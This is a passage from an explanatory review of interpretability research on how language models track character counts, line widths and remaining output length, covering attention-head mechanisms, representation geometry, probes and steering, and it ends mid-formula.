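Gurnee and colleagues reached a similar result without Fourier analysis. They simulated 100 points on the surface of a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve, where the similarity between two points oscillates as they get farther apart along the curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembles the seam of a baseball.

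In Haiku, the average activations, the probes and the feature directions all show ringing. Through the early layers, the peaks become narrower and the ripples higher with each layer, as the derivation predicts for a sharper estimate. Fourier waves explain at most 10 per cent less of the variance in the character-count curve than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible. Some mismatch is expected because a line of text has a beginning and an end and because the tuning curves widen. The curve is "optimal" only in that it is the best fit to a chosen pattern of similarity in a chosen number of dimensions. The derivation does not explain why training produces that pattern or that number.

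The statistics of the training text partly explain how models represent ordered words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) assumes that how often two words in a series such as months or years occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the series. Under this assumption, it proves that the principal components of the learned embeddings are waves, with months forming a closed loop and years an open curve. These predictions agreed well with word embeddings and with the internal representations of language models. The proof does not apply directly to character counts, since no word in the text stands for "42 characters so far". But neighbouring counts usually call for nearly the same prediction, which could plausibly produce a similar pattern.

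### How attention heads add up token lengths

To get a total out of heads that only compute averages, the model uses the newline as a place to put the attention weight it doesn't need. Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a toy model of one head. At the start of a line, the head puts all its attention on the last newline. Each later token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ away from it, so after $j$ tokens the newline has $1 - \alpha j$ left. The newline contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in a fixed direction $u$ whose length is the token's number of characters $\ell_i$. The output is therefore

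$$\text{output} = \alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)\,u$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and three tokens of 4, 6 and 5 characters, the newline keeps 0.85 of the attention and the output has length $0.05 \times 15 = 0.75$. Dividing by 0.05 gives back the 15 characters. At 20 tokens the newline's share of the attention reaches zero, and the scheme fails beyond that. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so this head could count to about 90 characters. A line of 150 characters has about 33 tokens, so $\alpha$ would have to be 0.03 or less.

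The toy model leaves out how the head keeps the shares equal. In a softmax, a token's weight shrinks whenever another token joins the sum, unless the newline's score falls by the right amount at the same time. The toy output also lies on a straight line and has all the drawbacks of one.

In Haiku, several heads estimate the count together. Each head in layer 0, the model's first layer, attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The switch happens at a different point in the line for each head. One head, L0H1, attends only to the newline for about the first four tokens. During that time the line must be short, so the head's output raises the evidence for counts of 5 to 20 and lowers it for 30 to 80. Once the head stops attending to the newline, the line must have about eight tokens, and the output favours a count of about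 40. The lengths of the tokens it attends to then adjust this estimate. Tokens of fewer than four characters shift it towards 10 to 35, and tokens of five or more shift it upwards. Between about four and eight tokens, the head's output is a blend of the two cases.

Each layer-0 head is thus a rough detector that writes along roughly one direction. The curve appears when the residual stream adds the heads' outputs. Suppose one head's output grows from 0 to 1 along a direction $a$ over the first six tokens of a line, and a second head's output grows from 0 to 1 along a direction $b$ over the next six. Their sum moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), so its path turns a corner even though each head's output follows a straight line. More heads with overlapping ranges smooth this bend and add others. One head could not do this alone, because its output is a weighted average of linearly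 transformed inputs and can only bend as much as those inputs already do.

Information about token length comes from the embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14, and found that the averages lay roughly on a circle, with an extra ripple in the third dimension. The output-value part of each head turns these lengths into a shift towards higher or lower counts.

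The outputs of five layer-0 heads predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure but can also use the first estimate from the residual stream. With eleven heads across the two layers, the combined outputs reach 0.97. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, typical errors would be about 11 characters for the five heads and 7.5 for the eleven. The analysis leaves out the MLPs because attention outputs affect the count about four times as much, so it explains most of the mechanism but not all of it.

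### The same count in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models that anyone can download. The researchers took 1,000 web documents without newlines, wrapped them at 150 characters, and checked whether each model's most likely next token contained a newline wherever the line should break. They then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer.

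| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | $R^2$ of that probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |

Model size does not explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model, with an accuracy of 20 per cent, did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suggest that what the training data contains matters more, particularly how much of it is formatted text, though they did not train models on different data to test this. The probe worked about equally well on both Pythia models, but the larger one placed almost twice as many newlines correctly, so a readable count isn't enough to place newlines accurately. The smaller model may be worse at estimating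 the line width, comparing it with the count or guessing the next word.

In every open model, the best probe came at a later layer (from 3 to 18) than in Haiku, where the count is already clear after layer 1. T-Tech also found dictionary features with hill-shaped tuning curves. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one feature peaks at about 62 characters, and the peaks of the top 20 are spread over almost the whole line. The averages form a smooth curve in the stronger models, mostly within three dimensions rather than six.

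T-Tech describe their probing as correlational. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports an intervention on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the count's three main dimensions at layer 5 greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. An ideal helix accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. Fine-tuning the model on line breaking raised this only to 73 per cent, while training it directly towards a helix raised it to 93 per cent. The small gain from ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the task puts little pressure on the model to make its helix more perfect.

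### Could the waves come from the method?

Principal component analysis can produce waves that are not in the data. Shinn showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that it produces oscillating components from smooth signals that are only shifted relative to one another. Dyer and Kording warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023) that plotting such components against each other often yields shapes that seem meaningful. Biologists call a related effect the horseshoe. In *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data*, simulated data in which only neighbouring samples resembled each other gave wave-shaped first and second components.

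The derivation of ringing shows why, since it assumes only that similarity depends on distance, which is nearly true of almost any quantity that changes gradually along a line. If a model represented the character count with ten overlapping features at right angles to one another, a plot of the principal components would still show a wavy curve. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) demonstrates this with 366 dates. It gave each of 12 dictionary features its own axis, so that the angles between the feature directions could not affect the plot. The plot still showed a curve, which must have come from how the features switch on and off together.

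The objection is strongest against one of T-Tech's measurements. They calculated how quickly the curve turns in its first two dimensions and found that a full turn would take about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The lines in their test set were 150 characters long. For smoothly ordered data, the length of the series determines the periods of the main waves, so the 155-character figure may reflect the length of the test lines rather than a property of the models. Wrapping the text at 80 characters and measuring the period again would help check this.

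*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that an analysis of averages describes the centre of each group, but individual tokens may lie far from that centre. For Haiku, the classifier's error of 5 characters gives some idea of this scatter because it was measured on single tokens.

Much of the evidence from Haiku does not depend on the plots. The tuning curves come from averaging the activity of single features. The similarities between feature directions are direct measurements of angles, and they ring, whereas features at right angles would have similarities of zero. One version of the patching experiment replaced the whole average vector, without using principal components, and changed the model's predictions. The ablations in Haiku and Llama did use principal components to choose what to remove, but the damage they did to newline prediction doesn't depend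 on the curve's shape. These results establish that the models hold the count in a few dimensions and use it, but not that the bends in the curve matter.

Experiments on other variables suggest that bends can matter. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?", and moved its layer-28 activations step by step from one answer to another. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations, the most likely answer passed through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved in a straight line, the most likely answer jumped between values that were not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single value. By their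 measure, outputs along the curve stayed 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line.

This comparison favours the curve because the curve passes through averages of normal activations and the straight line doesn't. A test in the opposite direction gives stronger evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues specified a sequence of normal outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path it found matched the fitted curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, against 0.42 for a straight line. The match was looser for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise reports that outputs change smoothly as activations move along curves for colour and temperature.

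None of these steering experiments used character counts. The best evidence that the shape of the count's curve matters comes from the attention heads that read the count. These heads rotate the curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which would be impossible if the counts lay on a straight line through the origin.

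## When to break the line

A model needs the line width and the length of the next word, as well as the character count, to place a newline. Gurnee and colleagues used two prompts wrapped at 50 characters to trace a single decision through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is the text about atomic number 13 from their patching experiment.

| Line | Characters | With the next word added |
|---|---|---|
| After gallium was ruled out due to melting point. | 49 | 53 ("the") |
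| the engineers on the project chose the chemical | 47 | 55 ("element") |
| element with atomic number 13, also called | 42 | 51 ("aluminum") |

The other prompt has "50" in place of "13", so the next word is "tin", which fits because it ends at character 46. Both prompts have a character count of 42 and eight characters remaining, so whether the line should break depends only on the next word, and the model has to account for that word's length before writing it.

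Gurnee and colleagues began with an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly the features active on one prompt raise or lower one another's activity. In the graph for the "aluminum" prompt, features for the width of the previous line and position in the current line activate features for the distance to the end of the line. These combine with features for the planned next word to activate features that predict a newline.

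### Newline tokens hold the line width

The model represents line width only at newline tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues had not expected. Features at each newline respond to the number of characters since the previous newline, and their ranges overlap like those of the character-count features. A partly different set of heads does this counting. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the usual heads put their spare attention on the last newline, which needs some adjustment when the current token is itself a newline.

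The length of a finished line is only a clue to the document's width. If a line has $\ell$ characters and the next word has $w$ letters, the width $k$ satisfies

$$\ell \le k < \ell + 1 + w$$

because the line fitted and the next word, with its space, did not. The first line of the prompt puts the width between 49 and 52, and the second puts it between 47 and 54. Strictly, then, the width could be 52, which would leave room for "aluminum" and a full stop. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such limits.

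They also did not find out how the model combines the lengths of several lines. They suggest that it might take the longest line so far, or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. The first four lines of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. Their maximum is 40, which is the correct width, while their plain average is 37.5. An average will generally be too low because most lines end before the limit. But a maximum would be too high after a single overlong line, and it would not adjust if the document switched to a narrower width.

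Models place line breaks more accurately when they have seen more earlier lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* measured how far Llama-3.1-8B's first predicted newline fell from the right place in text wrapped at up to 300 characters. The average error was 13.5 characters, but it was 32.9 when the model had seen only one to three earlier lines. Errors were also larger at greater widths. Fine-tuning on line breaking reduced the two averages to 4.6 and 6.8.

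Better counting does not seem to explain this improvement. When the researchers copied the fine-tuned model's layer-5 helix for the character count into the original model, the average error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a better estimate of the width or a better comparison between width and count.

### Rotating one curve to meet the other

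The current token holds the character count, and an earlier newline token holds the line width. An attention head can compare them by matching a query from the current token with a key from the newline. Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that do this boundary heads. In the attribution graph, the feature that contributed most to the query represented a current count of 35 to 50 characters, and the feature that contributed most to the key represented a previous line length of 40 to 60.

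In the residual stream, the curves for count and width are only loosely aligned. Gurnee and colleagues compared a probe direction for each count $i$ with one for each width $k$. The cosine similarity was highest when $i = k$, but was still only about 0.25 (identical directions would score 1). They then multiplied the count directions by a boundary head's $W_Q$ and the width directions by its $W_K$. The similarity rose to nearly 1, and each count now best matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

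A circle is enough to show how this works. Suppose count $i$ lies at an angle of $\omega i$ and width $k$ at an angle of $\omega k$. The query matrix turns the count forward by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, and the score becomes

$$\cos\left(\omega(k - i - \varepsilon)\right)$$

This is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain, whatever the line width. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a count of 42 on a 50-character line scores 1, and so does a count of 92 on a 100-character line. Rotary embeddings use the same identity to compare token positions, but their designers build in the rotation, whereas this model learned it in training and uses it to compare character counts.

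One slow rotation gives only an imprecise answer. If $\omega$ is 2 degrees, the score with 12 characters remaining is still 0.99. The score from a second pair of dimensions that turns by 10 degrees per character would be 0.77 at the same point, so adding that pair narrows the peak. To shift both pairs by eight characters, the head must then turn the first by 16 degrees and the second by 80. Gurnee and colleagues point out that most rippled curves can't be shifted this way, since no linear map slides them along themselves. A curve built from Fourier waves can be, and so can Haiku's.

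The ringing in the two curves also produces weak false matches between counts and widths that are far apart. The softmax makes these mostly harmless. For example, if a true match scores 8 and a false one scores 2, their weights differ by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400.

The query-key part of the head handles the distance, so the output-value part can separately copy what kind of separator the head found. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the same method therefore works for lines that end in a double newline or a vertical bar.

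### Three heads for one scale

A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. Its output rises until the line is a certain distance from the end and then falls, so it can be the same on either side of the peak. In Haiku, one head's output is almost the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17.

Other heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity. Suppose head A's response is 1 when 11 characters remain and falls by 0.1 for each character more or fewer, until it reaches zero. Its response is then 0.4 when either 5 or 17 characters remain. If head B has the same shape but peaks when 6 characters remain, its response is 0.9 at 5 and zero at 17, so the two heads together distinguish the two cases.

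Haiku uses three such heads in one layer. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining, up to 39, and measured how each head's output changes along the probes' main directions. The output of the head that confuses 5 and 17 changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and between 15 and 20. The second head's output changes most between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies almost along a line, but the sum of the three outputs traces a curve in two dimensions, with the values spaced evenly along it. These two dimensions account for 92 per cent of the variance, whereas the character count needs six. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller range of values.

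After finding the first boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others, because one head's output could not curve enough to represent the whole range. Similar groups of about three heads occur in several layers. These heads produce a family of features, about a third of the way through the model, that respond to particular distances from the end of the line. The researchers liken these features to boundary cells in animal brains, which respond at particular distances from a wall.

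Two interventions like those on the character count show that the model uses the number of characters remaining. In the first, removing the two-dimensional subspace greatly increased the model's loss where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, Gurnee and colleagues patched in different values for the characters remaining at the last token of the "aluminum" prompt, which changed how strongly the model predicted a newline. The word "aluminum" needs ten characters, including its space and a full stop, so the model should stop predicting a newline once the edited value reaches about ten.

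### Comparing the space left with the next word

Boundary features don't depend on the next word, so they can't distinguish the "tin" prompt from the "aluminum" prompt. The model compares the next word's length with the space left in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90 per cent of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and each set curved only moderately.

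This arrangement makes the decision easy to compute. As a simplification, let one axis hold the characters remaining, $r$, and a second axis at right angles hold the length of the next word including its space, $n$. The "tin" prompt lies at (8, 4) and the "aluminum" prompt at (8, 9). The word fits when $n \le r$, so the formula

$$\text{break score} = n - r - 0.5$$

is negative for "tin", at −4.5, and positive for "aluminum", at 0.5. In two dimensions the boundary between the cases is a straight line, and in more dimensions it is a flat plane. A single feature can read off the answer from the residual stream. If both quantities pushed the activation in the same direction, the model would see only their sum. Eight characters remaining with a four-character word would then look the same as three remaining with a nine-character word, although only the first word fits.

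Gurnee and colleagues found such a plane using the averages and tested it on individual tokens. It separated real line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that in 91 per cent of random pairs of one break and one non-break, the break lay further towards the "break" side. Some errors come from reducing the activations to three dimensions. Others arise because the researchers labelled each position using the word that actually came next, while the model sometimes predicts a different one.

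The plane by itself shows only that the information is readable. The attribution graph connects that information to the output. The graph's most influential feature is a break predictor, which is active when the next word would overrun the line. Its two strongest inputs are a boundary feature and a feature that promotes the word "aluminum". The break predictor raises the probability of a newline and lowers that of "aluminum".

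The model also has break suppressors, which respond when the next word will only just fit and make a newline less likely. Some break predictors and suppressors also lower the probability of all long tokens. This is useful if the model has guessed the next word wrongly, since any word that belongs on the line must be short enough to fit.

In principle, a model could handle every possible next word at once. It would first predict words as if the text had no line breaks, then transfer the probability of every word that is too long to the newline:

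$$P(\text{newline}) = \sum_{w:\, n(w) > r} P_0(w)$$

Here $P_0(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ without line breaks, and $n(w)$ is its length including the space. If the model gave "aluminum" 0.6, "aluminium" 0.3 and "Al" 0.1, and only "Al" fit on the line, the newline should get 0.9 and "Al" should keep 0.1. Haiku does not appear to work this way. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with those for the same text without newlines, and the two distributions were quite different. The model seems to depend more on the length of its most likely next word.

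After a line break, the unused space on the previous line is a clue to the next word. Another family of features at the newline records how many characters were left when the line ended. If the line in the "aluminum" prompt ends at 42 characters, eight short of the limit, the next word must have at least eight letters, because a shorter one would have fit. This rules out "tin" but allows "aluminum", which has exactly eight.

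### Strings that disturb the count

If a model measures a line by attending to the previous newline, drawing that attention elsewhere should cause errors. Gurnee and colleagues looked for text that would do this and found that some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one newline to the previous one, attend to the string "@@" in git diffs. A git diff lists the changes between two versions of a program, and "@@" marks the start of a block of changes. It can make sense there to start counting from the marker rather than from the newline.

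They then inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths. This disrupted the model's prediction of a newline, to which it had previously given a probability of 0.79. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline.

Counting from "@@" would make a finished line seem shorter than it is. If "@@" stood 20 characters before the end of a line, the model might estimate the line width as 20. Boundary heads respond only when the current count is slightly below the width, so at a count of 42, which is 22 past that estimate, they might not respond at all. This would explain why the newline became less likely, even though a shorter width might be expected to cause earlier breaks. Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the error through each step.

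To check whether any odd string would have the same effect, they inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places. Half of the strings repeated a single character, but this made no clear difference. Most strings moderately lowered the probability of a newline but left it as the top prediction. A few, including "@@", ">>", "}}", ";|" and "||", lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or separators. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more.

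This correlation fits the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove it. Code symbols may also indicate that the text is no longer prose wrapped at a fixed width, which would make a newline less likely for a different reason. Restoring the original attention pattern while leaving "@@" in the text would help separate the two explanations.

Gurnee and colleagues got stronger evidence from a more direct task, in which the model compared the lengths of two lines. Inserting "@@" into one line changed the model's answer, whichever order the options came in. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line as the shorter one. This would happen if the model measured the marked line from "@@" onwards, and a general confusion about whether the text is code doesn't easily explain it. Gurnee and colleagues compare these errors to visual illusions, in which a misleading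 cue changes how long a line looks, but they don't claim that the causes are the same.

### Long words and uncertain counts

The separating plane uses the length of the next token, but whether to break the line depends on the length of the whole word. With eight characters remaining, the first token of "antidisestablishmentarianism" might fit even though the full word and its space need 29 characters. A model that checked only the first token would start the word and run over the limit. Gurnee and colleagues accept that Haiku must have another mechanism for such words, but they could not identify it.

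It is also unclear how the model handles errors in its count. After layer 1, the typical error is 5 characters, yet "aluminum" overruns the line by only one. Suppose the model estimates that eight characters remain, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The chance that eight or fewer actually remain is then about 54 per cent, so a break should be only slightly more likely than not. Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. The estimate becomes more precise in later layers, which may explain the difference, but the model could also be overconfident.

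Open models predict line breaks with less certainty. At the places where a line should break, T-Tech added up the probability that each model gave to all tokens containing a newline. The average was between 0.05 and 0.10 for the GPT-2 models, 0.39 for Pythia-410m, 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B. These figures combine uncertainty about the count, the width and the next word, so they don't show how much each contributes. T-Tech did not look for boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues published attribution graphs for a line-breaking prompt in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but left analysis of the graphs to others.

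The experiments also leave out much of the variety in real documents. Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model adapts when the line width changes partway through a text or when plausible next words differ greatly in length. They did not examine markup such as links and footnotes, where some source characters never appear on the printed page.

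## How much output is left to write

When the length of a sentence or an answer matters, the model has to track how much is left to write, as with a line of wrapped text.

Researchers first found counters of this kind in translation systems built on LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a memory from one word to the next. Shi, Knight and Yuret showed in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length* (2016) that a group of hidden units in these systems had learned to control the length of the translation. *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders* (2016) described a summariser whose memory initially holds the desired length. The network can learn to subtract a fixed amount for each word it writes. A transformer has no running memory to subtract from, so at every new token it has to compare the current position with a target stored at some earlier token.

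### A sentence of exactly ten words

In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) traced this comparison in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They used prompts like "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'." When they asked for fewer than 11 words, almost every sentence had exactly the right length. When they asked for 24, the median error was less than four words.

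To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that asked for the same last word but different lengths. Suppose the target is six words in one prompt and ten in the other, and the model begins both sentences with the same five words. The researchers stopped the ten-word sentence after those five words and patched in activations from the six-word prompt at a single token. If those activations carry the target length, the requested last word, "telescope", should become a likely sixth word. This happened when they patched the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, at layers from about 4 to 18. After layer 18, the effect almost disappeared. The model therefore copies the target length to "-word" by about layer 4, and later tokens have retrieved it from there by layer 18.

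To find what carries the target to later tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much each attention head in layer 18 brought from "-word". Heads 24, 28 and 30 stood out, and the researchers call them countdown heads. Head 28 is most active fairly early in the sentence, head 24 becomes active around the middle, and head 30 peaks just before the end. Their combined output rises smoothly until the last word.

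They identified these heads by the size of their outputs rather than by removing them, so the causal evidence is more direct for the token and the layer than for each head. They also plotted the outputs against the fraction of the sentence already written. The plot alone doesn't show whether the heads respond to that fraction or to the number of words left. For example, at three-quarters of the way through, a 12-word sentence has three words left and a 24-word sentence has six.

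### Lengths the model has to infer

Earlier text can imply the length of what comes next. If a document has quoted two access codes of 24 characters each, a third will probably have 24 as well. Dunefsky and colleagues tested this with random base64 strings (letters and digits used to encode data) in backticks. After two strings of equal length, the model predicted that the third would be about as long.

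They suspected that the closing backtick stores the length of the string it ends, much as newline tokens in Claude 3.5 Haiku store the length of the line. They took prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, replaced the activations at the first two closing backticks with those from prompts with strings of 10 to 24 characters, and recorded where in the third string the model first predicted a closing backtick. The predicted length shifted to the shorter value, nearly as accurately as if the prompt had contained short strings. The patch replaced everything at those tokens, but because the strings were random, the main difference was their length.

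The model seems to store stated and inferred lengths in a similar form. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the keys that the countdown heads read in three kinds of prompt: "-word" in requests for sentences, closing backticks after base64 strings, and the markers that close DNA sequences. (All three heads share one set of keys, because this model computes a single set for every eight heads.) For each length $\ell_A$ in one kind of prompt, they found the length $\ell_B$ in another kind whose key was most similar. The pairs lay close to a straight line,

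$$\ell_B \approx m\,\ell_A,$$

with an $r^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97. Here $m$ acts as a conversion rate between units. If $m$ were 3 for words and base64 characters, the key for a 10-word sentence would most resemble the key for a 30-character string. The keys thus appear to hold an amount on a common scale, whatever unit the text uses. The researchers did not patch a length from one kind of prompt into another, which would show whether the heads treat the two as interchangeable.

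### The same geometry in two models

The keys for string lengths from 5 to 49 characters lie on a curve, and the queries for positions in the current string lie on a similar curve. For heads 24 and 30, a query best matches the key whose length equals the current position. Head 28's queries best match slightly longer lengths, so it responds earlier. The similarities also show ringing. Dunefsky and colleagues recognised this as the arrangement that the boundary heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku use to compare character count with line width. Two models from different companies therefore use very similar mechanisms for wrapping lines, writing sentences of a set length and completing strings.

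The curves and the ringing are weak evidence by themselves, because almost any quantity that changes gradually produces them. The alignment of keys with queries is more specific evidence, because the comparison depends on it. But attention has few other ways to compare two quantities, so different models may learn this one independently. The evidence is also narrow. Gurnee and Ameisen worked on both studies, and the experiments on Llama replaced whole activations rather than moving them along the curve. T-Tech's results for smaller open models cover only the curves.

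### Tweets, hashes and haiku

Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other places where the model counts down. They averaged the layer-18 attention output at a given distance from the end of a set-length sentence and subtracted the average at all other positions. The resulting probe should respond at the same distance from any endpoint the model is counting down to. They ran such probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and on 5,000 chat conversations.

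The probes responded strongly towards the end of several kinds of text:

- **SHA-256 hashes**, which always have 64 hexadecimal characters, so the label "sha256" is enough to fix the length
- **cells in plain-text tables**, whose width the model can infer from the row above
- **sequences of coin tosses** and **rounded decimals**, where the text sets the number of characters or digits
- **tweets quoted in news articles**, where the model must first recognise that it is reading a tweet, and where the limit is only a maximum
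- **haiku**, where the response was highest at the newline after the second line and negative at the newline after the first, so the probe may follow progress through the whole poem

Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the strongest examples, and the researchers picked the ones that interested them. These examples are varied, but they don't show how often the heads count down in ordinary text, or how often the probes respond when nothing is about to end. The researchers also didn't remove the heads to see whether the model would then misjudge the length of a hash or a table cell. One example, a set of equally long DNA sequences, prompted their experiments with repeated strings.

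### Answers with no set length

Most answers have no target length, but companies that run language models still want to predict when each answer will end, to help schedule work on their servers. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear probe can read the remaining length from three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B. Two of their seven datasets are counting exercises in which the prompt fixes the length of the output. The other five contain ordinary questions, including school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and trivia.

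One probe predicts the total length of the answer from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. On the five sets of ordinary questions, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of always guessing the median length. For Llama on GSM8K, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average, compared with 58.7 for the median guess.

About half of this improvement could come from visible features of the question. A regression given only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5 tokens. Any prediction will also have some error, because models choose each token partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each question, the length of a typical answer differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other nine. The probe is therefore closer to the best possible prediction than its error of 42 tokens suggests.

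A probe like this could succeed for three different reasons. The model might plan a length before it starts writing and later use that plan to decide when to stop. It might keep an estimate that it revises as it writes. Or the probe might pick up only the type of question, which correlates with length even if the model doesn't represent length.

### Length or type of question

Question type alone can predict output length well enough to be mistaken for evidence that the model has planned its length. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of easy questions, which take 1,000 tokens on average, and hard ones, which take 5,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000 within each group. A probe that only distinguishes easy questions from hard ones will predict 1,000 or 5,000. Its predictions have a variance of 4 million, while the real lengths have a variance of 5 million, so the correlation between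 them is $\sqrt{4/5} \approx 0.89$.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) predicted the length of this working from activations at the marker that opens it. For models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the actual lengths at more than 0.8. They concluded that the models plan the length in advance, and Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, also treat probe results for response length as evidence of planning. But a representation of difficulty could account for much of the correlation that Sheng and colleagues found, because their questions came from MATH, which has five levels of difficulty, and harder questions lead to longer working.

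Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, obtained much weaker predictions when they looked at 12 tasks separately. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the tasks. On most tasks, activations from the start of the reasoning predicted its length poorly. The smaller model had two clear exceptions, one of which was Parity, where the model decides whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. The model works through the list item by item, so a longer list means longer reasoning, and the probe needs only the length of the input to predict the length of the reasoning. The prediction failed on another task, in which the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two points in a network rather than on the size of the input.

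Probes also transfer poorly between datasets. In Llama, a probe that Merzouk and colleagues trained on long reasoning texts had 1.54 times the error of always guessing the median on GSM8K. Part of this error could come from scale, since a probe may find a useful direction but assign the wrong number of tokens to each step along it. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that the model has a single internal estimate of remaining length that works the same way for every kind of question. Length probes at the end of the prompt clearly pick up the question's type and difficulty, and on GSM8K they also pick up something beyond its words and length.

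### Estimates revised while writing

There is better evidence for a running estimate. If a model only had an initial estimate $\hat T$ of the total, the best prediction of the number of tokens left after $t$ tokens would be $\hat T - t$. If it revises the estimate, a probe on the current activation should do better than this countdown. Merzouk and colleagues compared the two methods, and the table shows each one's error for Llama-3.1-8B as a fraction of the error from always guessing the median.

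| Dataset | Initial estimate minus tokens written | New reading at each token |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| MATH | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Across the three models, the new reading was more accurate in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and ordinary dataset, and only slightly worse in the other four. The activations must therefore gain information about the remaining length during writing. The model need not maintain this information as a number, because the activations will also reflect that an answer has reached its last calculation, for example, and a probe can learn that little text usually follows.

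If a model revises its estimate of how much it has left to write, the estimate should rise when it discovers a mistake. Merzouk and colleagues looked at 55 places where a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, wrote "Wait" in its answers to GSM8K questions. The probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by an average of 72.8 tokens at these places, but fell by 0.7 at comparable positions without "Wait". However, the probe may just have learned that a lot of text tends to follow "Wait". Almost all the examples also came from answers on which the probe was already very inaccurate. In one, its prediction jumped from 71 tokens to 277 when 802 remained.

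Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, predicted progress instead of the number of tokens left. They labelled each reasoning token with its relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and fitted a linear probe to the final layer of two reasoning models based on DeepSeek-R1. The probe tracked progress well enough to display a loading bar, but a value of 0.5 can mean 200 tokens left or 2,000. The stages of a solution also use different language, from restating the problem to giving a final answer, so the probe could recognise the stage without any estimate of length.

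### Making answers longer or shorter

Several researchers have tried to change the length of the output by adding a vector to the model's activations, a method called steering. Merzouk and colleagues added the direction their probe had found, $w$, at every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

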